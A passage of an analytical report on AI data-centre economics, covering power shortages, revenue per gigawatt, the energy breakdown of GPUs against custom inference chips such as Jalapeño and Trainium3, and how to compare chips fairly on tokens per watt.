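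The extra output requires 3,000 more cards. If each card costs $2,400 a year ($12,000 over five years, ignoring other costs), the method used for chips A and B gives a break-even of $8,400 per kilowatt-year. Power has to be very scarce before this is worth doing with new cards. It makes more sense for an operator with old GPUs that are already paid for, but that operator also has less need for a new chip.

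### Whether power is the limit in late 2026

New grid connections take five to ten years in many places, according to the IEA. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines about five. In Texas, the queue of large customers waiting for a connection, about three-quarters of them data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026. Texas has never used more than 85 gigawatts at one time. The IEA warns against treating such queues as forecasts, since developers will never build many of the projects.

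Forecasts elsewhere in the United States are gloomy too. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. The study found that PJM, the grid operator whose region includes Northern Virginia's data centres, could start to miss its reliability standard by 2030. In the worst case, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times as often as its planning rule allows.

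Many planned sites will open late or never. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that Goldman Sachs expects only 50–60% of planned data centre capacity to come online. Shortages of skilled workers and equipment are part of the reason, so Goldman's figure reflects more than the power shortage. Local opposition has become another obstacle. Arshad reports that voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November.

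The insurance broker Howden calculates that the power going to US data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by only 2%. This comparison is widely repeated, but it is little help in estimating when the power will run out, because data centres started from a very small base and still took only about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025.

Developers are also building their own gas plants. Kauf (2026), in IEA slides also titled *Key questions on energy and AI*, counts 47 gigawatts of such projects for US data centres. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of them. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply data centres with 15–27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. A site that relies on its own plant has to build 30–70% more capacity than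 it needs and, given the wait for turbines, may be no better off than if it had waited for the grid.

The shortage has slowed construction but not stopped it. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of AI-focused data centres more than tripled in 18 months. The agency expects data centres worldwide to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly double the 485 they used in 2025. This forecast has barely changed from a year earlier because the investment boom and the tighter bottlenecks roughly cancel out.

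### What waiting for power costs

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates how a delay affects the cost of electricity. In one of its cases, power from a new gas plant costs about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $1,800 per kilowatt-year. Chip B becomes the better choice only at $2,500 per kilowatt-year, so chip A is still the better choice for an operator who could have such a plant immediately.

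The result changes if the chips arrive before the power. The paper adds the cost of idle chips, at $1–4 per chip per hour, for sites with 24,000 and 500,000 GPUs. Electricity then costs about $0.60 to $1.95 per kilowatt-hour, or $5,300 to $17,000 per kilowatt-year, and chip B is clearly the better choice. Varying the price of natural gas from about $3 to almost $13 per million British thermal units changes the total by less than 5% in either direction.

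These figures assume the operator has bought chips it can't use. A company that times its chip orders to match its power supply avoids the cost of idle chips, but still loses the sales it could have made with more power. The value of a kilowatt therefore varies widely between companies. A company with an empty building already connected to power would pay nothing for another kilowatt, while one with a warehouse full of unused GPUs might pay many times the normal rate.

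A high profit per kilowatt doesn't prove that power is the scarce input. The same paper uses a rental price of $2.40 an hour for an Nvidia GPU and an average draw of 7.3 kilowatts for a server with eight of them. At those figures, each kilowatt-hour brings in about $2.63, about 33 times its cost at 8 cents. Most of that revenue pays for the chips. If the operator had spare power but couldn't get any GPUs, the extra kilowatts would earn nothing, and the profit would go to whoever had GPUs to sell.

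Chips are also scarce. The IEA cites estimates that the supply of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027, roughly as much as it expects to be installed. Worldwide, memory may therefore limit construction about as tightly as power does. *Photons = Tokens* argues that hardware was the limit in 2024. It compares the roughly 125 tokens per person per day that AI systems produced with the 44,500 that the available energy could have supported. But this comparison overstates how much power companies could have used, because energy elsewhere in the country doesn't help a data centre that is waiting for a grid connection.

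Premise 3 is therefore true of many individual sites, especially in the United States. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a study of AI energy use, also describes many AI data centres as power-constrained. Premise 3 is less clearly true of the industry as a whole, because the shortage of memory would soon limit how much extra power it could use.

### How long the shortage might last

In a 2026 interview published by The Transcript Desk as *Gavin Baker on Orbital Compute, TSMC, and Frontier Models*, Baker said he expected the power shortage to begin easing in 2027 or 2028. Turbine makers are adding capacity, companies are learning to generate power with repurposed jet engines, and he thinks high prices will bring out other sources. He was more worried about the supply of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, because it depends so much on how fast TSMC chooses to expand. He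 made an exception to his power forecast for a political backlash, and passed on an infrastructure investor's view that zoning and approval had become bigger obstacles than energy or chips. November's local votes make that exception look more important than when he spoke.

Huang expects the opposite order. In Patel's podcast interview *Jensen Huang*, he called chip and packaging capacity a two-to-three-year problem and said that no bottleneck in Nvidia's supply chain lasts longer than that. He worried instead about energy, which he said takes "a long time". This forecast suits Nvidia, because customers who expect enough chips but too little power will keep planning large orders and will pay more for efficient chips.

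The IEA's lead times support Huang's view of which bottleneck will ease first, though the agency is more cautious than he is about chips. It expects the memory shortage to last until at least late 2027, while a grid connection requested today might not arrive until the 2030s. It thinks the physical limits on construction will start to ease after 2030.

The date matters a great deal to a company considering designing a chip, because a chip started now would do most of its work after 2028. If Baker is right, each kilowatt it saved might by then be worth between $700, the figure for ordinary electricity, and $1,800, the figure for new gas power, and the operator in the two-chip example should choose chip A. If connections stay as slow as the IEA reports, each kilowatt saved could be worth several thousand dollars.

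### Revenue per gigawatt

Chip sellers like to reduce the revenue formula to revenue per gigawatt. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* tells operators to divide a site's power among cheap and expensive services, multiply each service's output by its price and add up the results. Huang did this on stage in March, giving a quarter of a gigawatt to each of four services, one of them free, and suggesting prices of $3, $6 and $45 per million tokens for the faster and smarter ones. On these assumptions, he said, Rubin would earn five times as much as Blackwell from the same power.

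The table below follows his method with invented outputs that bring the total close to the $30 billion that Lockwood quotes for Blackwell.

| Service | Power | Tokens per joule | Price per million tokens | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 250 MW | 2 | $0 | $0 |
| Medium | 250 MW | 0.5 | $3 | $11.8 billion |
| High | 250 MW | 0.2 | $6 | $9.5 billion |
| Premium | 250 MW | 0.02 | $45 | $7.1 billion |
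| Total | 1 GW | | | $28.4 billion |

The premium service produces 1% as many tokens as the free one but earns a quarter of the revenue. Total revenue therefore depends heavily on how many people will pay $45, which does not depend on the chip.

Lockwood points out that the figure leaves out the price of the site and is based on customers using every chip all year. He cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's output falls by 70–80% in two years, so revenue doesn't stay at its first-year level. He adds that getting started takes time. Microsoft had its first rack of Blackwell GPUs running in October 2024, but more than a year passed before OpenAI released a model trained on such racks.

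Similar mistakes appear in friendly analyses. In January, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia resets the economics of AI factories, again* (2026) repeated Huang's example of a $50 billion site where 10% better use of the chips is worth $5 billion, and said the money would flow "straight to the income statement". But the $5 billion is a one-time saving of a tenth of the purchase price. Spread over five years, it comes to $1 billion a year.

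A more serious weakness is that revenue per gigawatt assumes operators can sell every token at today's price. With a new chip that produces five times as many tokens per joule, the site in the table earns $142 billion only if customers buy five times as many tokens at the old prices. When every operator installs the new chip, they all have five times as many tokens to sell and must cut prices to sell them.

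How much revenue rises then depends on elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises the number of tokens sold by about 2%. If elasticity is constant at *e* and the whole market has five times as many tokens to sell, revenue is multiplied by 5^(1 − 1/*e*).

| Elasticity of demand | Price after a fivefold rise in output | Revenue of the gigawatt site |
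|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of the old price | $28 billion |
| 1.2 | 26% | $37 billion |
| 2 | 45% | $64 billion |
| No price cut needed | 100% | $142 billion |

SiliconANGLE expects the cost of a token to fall by about 90% and demand to rise about 15-fold, which implies an elasticity close to 1.2 if prices fall as much as costs. Revenue would then rise by half. Nobody knows the true elasticity, and it may be higher over several years, as cheap tokens lead people to invent new uses for them. Demand for tokens has grown very quickly so far, but the full fivefold gain that Huang described would require customers to want five times as many tokens without any discount.

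The objection is weaker for a chip that only one company owns. If that company is small compared with the market, its extra tokens hardly affect the price, and it can earn close to the full five times for as long as its rivals have nothing as good. Nvidia can't offer its customers this advantage, because it sells the same chip to all of them. A lab as large as OpenAI would lower the market price somewhat by itself, and the rest of its gain would shrink as competitors installed efficient chips.

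## Finding where a chip's energy goes and what a special-purpose design saves

Premise 4 is that a chip built for the workload yields more tokens per watt than a general-purpose one. The size of the gain depends on how a GPU uses its energy. A designer can save the energy a GPU uses for flexibility the model doesn't need, but any chip still has to fetch the weights and multiply by them.

Engineers measure the energy of a single operation in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. A chip that draws 1,000 watts uses a quadrillion picojoules every second.

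### What each operation costs

In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected figures for the energy used by each kind of operation on Nvidia's A100, then used them to predict the energy use of whole models. The predictions came within about 3–7% of the measured energy, so the figures are probably sound. The table restates the figures for one 16-bit number.

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
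|---|---|
| One multiplication or addition in a matrix unit | 0.7 |
| The same operation in a general-purpose unit | 13 |
| Reading the number from a core's own memory | 25 |
| Reading it from the cache that all cores share | 75 |
| Sending it to another GPU | 128 |
| Reading it from high-bandwidth memory | 210 |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the stacked memory beside the processor, which holds the weights and the KV caches. On the A100, reading a number from HBM takes 300 times as much energy as multiplying it. For its successor, the H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 picojoules per operation and 187 for reading a 16-bit number from HBM, a ratio of 360. The ratio grew because the energy per operation fell 26% between the two generations, while the energy per read fell only 11%.

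Moving data takes so much energy because of the wires. To send a bit, a chip charges or discharges a wire, and a wire twice as long takes roughly twice the energy. Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, gives the rule of thumb that reading a word of data takes about 5 picojoules from a small memory nearby and about 50 from a large memory spread across the chip. The large memory is made of many small ones, so the read itself still takes 5 picojoules, and the other 45 are used to carry the address there and the data back. Going off the chip takes about ten times more energy again.

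Some widely quoted figures overstate the energy needed to read memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives 1,300–2,600 picojoules for a 64-bit read from off-chip memory, a range that dates from much older chips. That is 20–41 picojoules per bit, compared with 11.7 for the H100. Using the old range overestimates the energy a chip saves by reading memory less often.

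### The energy of one token

The hypothetical machine in the batching example held 400 gigabytes of weights. If each weight takes 16 bits, that is 200 billion weights. If every new token also needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, this arithmetic takes 0.21 joules per token at the H100's rates, however many users the machine serves. The memory energy per token depends on how many users share each reading of the weights.

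| Users served together | KV cache per user | Data read per token | Energy for HBM, per token | Energy for arithmetic, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 GB | 402 GB | 37.6 J | 0.21 J |
| 50 | 2 GB | 10 GB | 0.93 J | 0.21 J |
| 200 | 2 GB | 4 GB | 0.37 J | 0.21 J |
| 50 | 20 GB | 28 GB | 2.6 J | 0.21 J |

The machine spends 180 times as much energy on reading memory as on calculating when it serves one user, but less than twice as much when it serves 200. Batching therefore saves far more energy than any change to the chip could, and it works on every chip. It doesn't reduce the energy spent on reading the KV cache, which accounts for 1.9 of the 2.6 joules in the last row.

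The table leaves out arithmetic on the KV cache, data movement inside the chip and the power the chip draws even when idle. These include most of the energy use that a custom design can remove.

### Where a working GPU's power goes

In *AMMA*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the attention step of a large open model, Qwen3-235B, on an H100 for a single user. Attention is the part of the calculation that reads the KV cache. The GPU's memory was more than 90% busy and only about 5% of its arithmetic capacity was in use, yet it drew 693 watts, almost its 700-watt limit.

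Yu and colleagues attribute 125 watts to static power, which the chip draws regardless of the work, and less than 200 watts to HBM. That leaves about 370 watts for the on-chip network, the shared cache and the control logic around the idle arithmetic units. The shared cache alone took 130 watts, although only about 13% of lookups found their data there, and under 1% did with long texts.

The total was measured, but the split comes partly from modelling software. Yu and colleagues are also proposing a rival design, and serving a single user is close to the worst case for a GPU. The savings implied by their breakdown are therefore near the upper end of what a special-purpose chip could achieve.

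Prefill uses energy quite differently. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured a B200, a GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, while it multiplied two large matrices at its 1,000-watt limit. Moving data took 17.9% of the energy. Reading the shared cache accounted for 8.0 percentage points of this, HBM for 3.8, transfers between the B200's two pieces of silicon for 3.1 and delivery to the cores for 3.0. The other 82% went to arithmetic, instructions and background power.

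A GPU can avoid losing time to slow memory reads by calculating while it waits, but the reads still use energy. When the GPU is at its power limit, that energy use also slows it down, because a GPU that uses less energy on each step can run at a higher clock rate.

### Fewer instructions and fewer reads

Before a GPU core can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the inputs. Dally estimates that this takes about 30 picojoules, adjusted to one older manufacturing process so that chip generations can be compared. Nvidia responded by having each instruction do more arithmetic.

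| What one instruction does | Energy for arithmetic | Energy for overhead | Overhead's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 95% |
| Four multiply-adds (about 2015) | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 83% |
| 64 multiply-adds, as a small matrix multiplication (2017) | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 21% |
| Current matrix instructions | | | about 11% |

Dally has a commercial reason to make the remaining overhead look small, and his figures cover only instructions, whereas Yu and colleagues found most of the waste in the cache and the network. Even so, a chip without instruction overhead has lost most of the large advantage it had over a GPU in 2015.

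A systolic array reduces the energy spent reading inputs. On the A100, a core uses 25 picojoules to read a 16-bit number from its own memory and 0.7 to calculate with it. In an array 16 units wide, each unit passes the number to its neighbour, so one read supplies 16 multiplications and the reading energy is 1.6 picojoules per multiplication. In an array 128 units wide, it falls to 0.2. Nvidia's matrix units also reuse each number several times, so a systolic array's advantage over them is smaller than this.

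Decode for a few users produces matrices too narrow to fill a wide array. Yu and colleagues calculate that an array 128 units wide would leave more than 87% of its units idle. They would instead use 96 arrays per memory stack, each 16 by 16, and accept more reads. GPUs also waste work on narrow matrices because they pad them with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that with small batches the A100 sometimes did 64 times as much matrix arithmetic as the model needed. This waste accounted for as much as 20.5% of the energy that varies with the work.

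### Smaller numbers and lower voltage

Multiplying two numbers combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the energy grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit multiplication takes about a quarter of the energy of a 32-bit one. The energy needed to move a number is proportional to its length, so moving half the bits takes half the energy.

Nvidia's four-bit format, NVFP4, takes 4.5 bits per number because every group of 16 numbers carries an eight-bit scale factor. Storing the invented machine's weights this way would shrink them from 400 gigabytes to about 113. With 50 users and short contexts, HBM energy would fall from 0.93 joules per token to 0.40, and arithmetic energy would fall even more steeply.

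Short number formats reduce accuracy, and much of the work in using them is choosing scale factors that keep the loss small. Nvidia GPUs have offered the energy saving from short formats since Blackwell, so a custom chip gains an advantage only if it can use even shorter numbers. Dally says upcoming GPUs will use fewer than four bits in some way, but he gave no details.

Voltage offers another large saving. The energy of switching a circuit is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage:

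switching energy ∝ *C* × *V*²

Halving the voltage cuts an operation's switching energy to a quarter. But transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, so the clock has to slow down, and the chip draws static power for longer on each job.

Suppose a job takes 100 joules, 80 for switching and 20 for static power. An engineer lowers the voltage to 70% and the clock to 60%. Switching energy falls by 51% to 39 joules (80 × 0.49), but static energy rises to 33 joules (20 ÷ 0.6) because the job runs longer. The job now takes about 72 joules, a saving of 28%. The operator also needs two-thirds more chips for the same output.

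Liu and colleagues found that the B200's voltage hardly changes at low clock speeds and rises steeply near the maximum, so the first step down from full speed saves the most. GPU operators can take that step too, as *The Joule Point* showed with the A100. A designer who expects power to be scarce can go further by including more arithmetic units and running them slowly at low voltage. This uses extra silicon to save power, so it suits a company in the same position as the buyer who should choose chip B.

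### Memory and networks under software control

A cache is memory where the hardware keeps data the program will probably need again, which suits programs whose data needs are hard to predict. A language model reads the same weights in the same order for every token, so software can schedule in advance what to put in fast memory and when to fetch it. The chip can then use plain on-chip memory without the circuits that search for data and select what to discard.

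*TokenJoule* also shows why an inference-only chip can go further here. When Karfakis and colleagues simulated chips with memory stacked directly on top, the best design for decode had no shared cache, while the best design for training kept one because the chip would otherwise have moved 2.6 times as much data to and from memory.

More on-chip memory shortens the wait for data but draws static power all the time. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) finds that the larger memory raises static energy significantly, even when the chip switches off the parts it isn't using.

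A laptop chip from AMD contains both a graphics processor and a processor made of tiles, small blocks that each have their own memory and follow a plan set by software. In *Programming AMD XDNA NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (2026), the tile processor did up to 6.5 times as much attention arithmetic per joule as the graphics processor. The factory process doesn't explain the difference, because both processors are on the same chip. The ratio would be smaller against a data-centre GPU, which has much stronger matrix hardware.

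Software can also reduce traffic by deciding which memory holds which data. Long, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Upright DRAM on Logic*, simulated a chip with memory on top of its cores. If the chip spread its data evenly over all the memory channels, 22.6 terabytes a second would cross the middle of the chip. When software put each core's weights in the memory directly above it, less than 0.2 terabytes a second crossed. By Dally's rule of thumb, reading nearby data takes about a tenth as much energy as reading distant data.

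The remaining traffic is regular. After each step, the cores or chips exchange partial results and add them up, an operation called a collective. A network designed for collectives can do this quickly while a slower general network handles everything else. The direct energy saving is small, since the simulated chip moved only 3.7 megabytes of partial results across its middle per layer, while it read 1.8 gigabytes from memory. A fast network helps mostly by shortening the time the rest of the chip spends waiting and drawing static power.

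### Jalapeño

OpenAI's engineers described the Jalapeño chip at the Hot Chips conference in August. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), it pairs each slice of cores with its own slice of HBM, so that a core's weights and KV cache are in the nearest memory. A separate low-latency network carries collective operations. Programs must specify when data moves between cores.

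TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, which draws on OpenAI's patents, describes the arithmetic units as a systolic array in which the weights stay in place while the data passes through, a design in the same broad family as Google's TPU. The programmer, rather than a hardware scheduler, assigns work to tiles.

Explicit control makes more work for programmers, who have to decide how to split up each calculation and when to fetch each block of data. A wrong choice leaves the chip waiting. OpenAI uses its own coding models for much of this work, but TechInsights still calls the software's maturity a weak point.

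OpenAI also decided to run prefill and decode on the same chip. Some operators use separate machines for the two phases and send each user's KV cache from one to the other. OpenAI's engineers argued that the balance between the phases keeps changing, so some of the separate machines would draw power while idle. Jalapeño keeps the cache in place and switches off the blocks that a phase doesn't need.

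The energy needed to move the cache is a poor reason for this choice. At the rates above, reading a two-gigabyte cache from one chip's memory, sending it over a link and writing it into another chip's memory would take about half a joule, assuming a write takes as much energy as a read. A 1,000-token answer on the invented machine takes more than 1,000 joules with 50 users. Any large energy saving from keeping the cache local would come from avoiding delay and idle chips.

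Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts but drew 550 or less in the tests reported in OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). The results don't separate the power used for arithmetic, memory and control, so outsiders can't tell how much each design choice contributes. OpenAI's engineers also acknowledged that real systems run well below the speed that the HBM alone would allow.

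### Trainium3

*AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, describes Amazon's Trainium3 as built from the start around tiles, which are rectangular blocks of a matrix. The chip fetches, multiplies and stores whole tiles, so it doesn't have to coordinate thousands of threads that each handle a few numbers, as a GPU does.

Special engines on the chip generate the list of memory addresses for each tile. Chen and colleagues found in tests that these engines let Trainium3 reach the full speed of its HBM even on small transfers, which they say Nvidia's GPUs can't do. Small transfers are common when a chip shares its memory between many users' caches.

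The tests measured speed, so they bear on energy only indirectly. A chip that waits for memory still draws static power. The H100's static power was 125 of its 693 watts, so if slow transfers doubled the time per token, they would add about 18% to the energy per token. A chip that reaches full memory speed would avoid this extra energy. Amazon's chip engineers taught Chen and colleagues the architecture and checked the experiments, which makes errors about the hardware less likely, but the comparison with Nvidia may not be neutral.

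Since introducing its first matrix units, Nvidia has added an engine for moving tiles in its Hopper generation and a dedicated memory for matrix results in Blackwell. Chen and colleagues present these additions as patches on an old design, but they also make GPUs more like tile machines.

### What specialisation can't save

All these chips use HBM, which their designers buy from memory makers. Karfakis and colleagues divide the 13.1 picojoules the A100 uses to read a bit into 4.6 inside the memory and 8.5 on the way through the GPU. A custom chip can't change the energy used inside the memory, but it can shorten the path through the chip. If a design like Jalapeño's halved the 8.5, reading a bit would take about 8.9 picojoules, a third less.

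A new kind of memory could change the figures for everyone, since Nvidia could buy it as easily as OpenAI could. Long and colleagues studied memory chips that stand upright on the processor, where there is far more room for connections than along its edge. With contacts that manufacturers have already demonstrated, this memory would carry 2.6 terabytes a second, compared with 8.9 for ordinary HBM. With contacts that manufacturers expect later, the figures would be 45 and 15.

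The factory process is also shared, since TSMC makes both Jalapeño and Nvidia's leading GPUs. Dally calculates that better processes account for only a factor of three in the 5,000-fold speedup of Nvidia's GPUs over 12 years. TechInsights says Jalapeño uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, while Blackwell uses a 4-nanometre one, so a small part of Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell probably comes from the process. Nvidia can close that part of the gap with its next chip.

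Some energy never reaches the accelerator. Power supplies lose some of it when they convert the grid's current to the low voltage that chips use, and the server's CPU needs power too. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that a module combining an Nvidia GPU with a CPU used 12.5% more energy than the GPU and its HBM alone, not counting losses in the power supply.

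The energy used by the processor beside an AI chip reduces the benefit of a better chip. If a GPU uses 100 joules for a job, a custom chip uses 60, and the processor beside either one uses 12.5, the custom chip is 1.67 times as efficient as the GPU, but its module is only 1.55 times as efficient (112.5 ÷ 72.5). Cooling takes roughly the same proportion of the power in both cases, so it doesn't change the ratio.

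### The most that removing overhead can gain

Suppose a GPU spends a fraction *f* of its energy on overhead that a perfect special-purpose chip wouldn't have. For every joule the GPU uses, the special-purpose chip still uses 1 − *f*, so its advantage in tokens per joule can't exceed

1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, which gives a program's overall speedup when one part of it runs faster.

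| Overhead as a fraction of energy (*f*) | Gain if the chip removes all of it | Gain if the chip removes half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times | 1.11 times |
| 0.4 | 1.67 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times | 1.43 times |

Dally's figures show that removing instruction overhead can now improve a chip's efficiency by less than it once could. When overhead took 95% of the energy, a chip without it could be up to 21 times as efficient. With the four-way instruction of about 2015, the limit was 6 times, and at today's 11% overhead it is 1.12 times.

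The possible gains are somewhat larger in the measurements of whole GPUs. If a chip could avoid all the data movement that Liu and colleagues found in matrix multiplication, which is impossible, its energy efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.22. In the single-user attention test, the network, cache and control logic took 53% of the power, so eliminating that power would improve efficiency by a factor of at most 2.1. For a service that spent 40% of its energy on work like the matrix test and 60% on work like the attention test, *f* would be about 0.39 and the limit 1.6.

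OpenAI's reported advantage of 1.5 to 1.9 times at peak throughput is close to that figure, though the comparison uses rated power and chips made on different processes. John Hennessy, a computer architect who became chairman of Google's parent company in 2018, described the easy gains from special-purpose designs as "largely harvested" in his slides for a January 2026 talk at Stanford. His position gives him good reason to promote custom chips, so his view carries more weight than the same remark would from Nvidia.

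The limit holds only if both chips do the same work in the same way. A chip can beat it by using less energy for the useful work, for instance with shorter numbers, a lower voltage or newer memory, or by serving more users at the same speed, which spreads the energy of reading the weights over more tokens. In a simulation by Karfakis and colleagues, doubling an A100's arithmetic speed cut decode energy per token by at most 6% if the operator left the settings alone, but by 31% if the operator used the extra speed for bigger batches. Nvidia can use all of these methods too, so gains beyond the limit come more from good engineering than from serving a single workload.

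Software changes can also reduce a GPU's overhead after it is sold. Liu and colleagues cut the B200's total energy by 5.5% by rewriting the matrix software. For that calculation, the most a special-purpose chip could gain by eliminating data movement fell from 1.22 times to 1.15 times.

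## Comparing chips fairly on tokens per watt

On the mixed service in the last section, a chip without a GPU's overhead could be at most about 1.6 times as efficient as the GPU. New software can improve an old GPU's efficiency by about as much. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how each setting changed the energy per token for more than 15 open models on servers with Nvidia H100s.

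| Change, on the same H100s | Energy per token |
|---|---|
| Serving software built for speed (vLLM or TensorRT-LLM) instead of the basic Transformers library | 25–40% lower |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights, Llama 3 405B | About 30% lower |
| Batches of 256 instead of 32, a 70-billion-weight model | About 25% lower |
| Prompts near 10,000 tokens instead of 2,000, Llama 3 70B | About three times higher |

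Using 25–40% less energy per token means producing 1.3 to 1.7 times as many tokens per joule. If the savings from software and 8-bit weights multiply, a well-tuned H100 is 1.9 to 2.4 times as efficient as an identical H100 on the slower settings. A test that tuned only one of two chips could therefore show a roughly twofold lead even if the chips were identical.

Even the ranking of the software depends on the job. vLLM and TensorRT-LLM used about three times as much energy in prefill as the other two programs tested, so long prompts with short answers could shrink their advantage. (The measurements deserve more trust than the commentary. Niu and colleagues write that energy rises faster than model size, but in their own example it rose 7.3-fold for 70 times as many weights.)

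### What both chips must have in common

A fair test meets these conditions:

1. Both chips run the same model in the same number format, and their answers pass the same accuracy check.
2. Both get the same prompts and write answers of the same length, and the tester counts the same tokens for each.
3. Users get the same interactivity from both and wait about as long for the first token.
4. The tester measures power at the same point in both systems.
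5. The comparison covers the whole range of interactivity.
6. The chips date from about the same year, and engineers have put similar effort into the software of each.

The accuracy check matters because a broken system can be very fast. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a bug in SGLang, a popular serving program, that put parts of the KV cache in the wrong places. In a test with a 127,500-token prompt, SGLang found the right answer in 2 of 128 cases before the repair and in all 128 after it. A benchmark that counted only tokens would have given the broken version a good score.

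The wait for the first token matters because operators can increase output by making it longer. When SGLang's developers made the software alternate more often between reading prompts and writing answers, output on one large model rose by 141%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

### A laptop against a data-centre GPU

*GreenBench* (Kannan, Firke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a MacBook Pro is 30 to 40 times as energy-efficient per token as a data-centre GPU when each serves one user. That comparison breaks several of the conditions for fairness.

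Kannan and colleagues didn't run a GPU but estimated that an H100 draws 400 watts and writes 100 tokens a second for a single user, or 4 joules per token. The laptop used about 0.20 joules per token with Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion weights. An H100 serving 20 people at once, each at 100 tokens a second, would match the laptop if its power draw stayed the same, and data centres batch far more users than that for a model this small. Kannan and colleagues acknowledge that GPUs depend on batching and that they tested one request at a time.

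The laptop's figure is also partly an assumption. Its sensors recorded at most 0.47 watts for the processor and graphics cores, but they don't cover memory, so Kannan and colleagues assumed 10 watts for the whole machine. Their largest ratio, 44, compares a 3-billion-weight model on the laptop with a 7-billion-weight model on the H100. With 7-billion-weight models on both machines, the ratio is about 20.

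The batching arithmetic from the start of the report also casts doubt on one of the laptop's speeds. Qwen 2.5 takes up 4.7 gigabytes, and the laptop supposedly wrote short answers with it at 96.9 tokens a second. Reading all the weights for every token at that speed would take about 455 gigabytes a second, but the laptop's memory can supply only 273 gigabytes a second. Something is wrong with that speed, which puts the energy per token in doubt too, because it was calculated from the speeds.

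### Where to measure the power

A tester can take the power figure from the chip's specification, from sensors on the chip, from the rack's power supply or from the site's grid connection. The specification is the easiest to find. It gives the rated power, which is the most the package should draw for long periods. That figure leaves out the CPUs, network switches, power conversion and cooling.

Sensors record the power a chip actually draws during a test, but they cover only the chip, and the reading depends on how heavily the software loads it. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns that sensor readings and site-level figures aren't interchangeable. SemiAnalysis publishes both but withholds the sensor figure when the readings look invalid.

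The main measure in SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt* counts all the power an operator has to reserve from the grid, including cooling. This is the right choice for premise 3, because a company short of electricity is short of grid capacity, and accelerators use only part of that capacity. But the measure depends on a model of the data centre, so an error in that model would change the result for every chip.

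### How InferenceX and AgentX work

InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis and formerly called InferenceMAX, meets most of the conditions above. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that every test is a script in a public repository, which an automated system runs on the real chip. Each point on the charts links to the log of its run, and anyone with the same hardware can repeat the test.

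In the older kind of test, each request has a fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer. The software runs the test at many loads, from a single user to hundreds, and records the interactivity and total output at each. The best points form a curve that runs from slow, cheap service to fast, expensive service. Buyers compare chips at the interactivity their customers need.

Coding agents hold long conversations with many turns rather than sending single requests of 8,000 tokens. They also pause while tools run and start helper agents. In August, SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which replays 393 recorded coding sessions from its staff. It replaces the private text with synthetic text but keeps the lengths, pauses, helper agents and pattern of repeated material.

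Requests to the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro had a median prompt of 88,000 tokens and a median answer of 413. Most of each prompt is earlier conversation, so a chip with room for more KV cache has an advantage. Nvidia's B300 GPU has 50% more HBM than the B200. In one test, a B300 server handled 384 sessions and had 91% of the prompt tokens cached in its HBM, while a B200 server with 196 sessions had 73% and fetched much of the rest from slower memory. A test with 8,000-token prompts would hardly show this difference.

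AgentX sets rules that make cheating harder. The server has to write an answer as long as the recorded one. Each session starts with a unique marker so that it can't reuse another session's cache, and a valid run lasts at least 15 minutes. SemiAnalysis is also trying out a speed measure that includes the wait for the first token. If a 413-token answer streams at 100 tokens a second after a four-second wait, the user effectively gets about 51 tokens a second.

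The benchmark's sessions come from one company's programmers, so its results are a weak guide to performance in chat or search. Nvidia maintains the open-source tool that generates the load, and SemiAnalysis lists Google, OpenAI, AMD and Nvidia among the project's supporters. Public scripts and logs reduce the risk that any of them tilts the results unnoticed.

The rankings also change quickly with software. AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro until 21 August, when improvements to vLLM put the B200 ahead. On GLM 5.3, Nvidia had a cost advantage of up to fivefold when both companies' chips ran SGLang, but an MI355X running AMD's own software beat Nvidia's GB300 over part of the range. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs do badly on Kimi K3 largely because nobody has written tuned code for that model on those chips.

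### Why Rubin is 2, 4, 10 or 30 times as efficient as Blackwell

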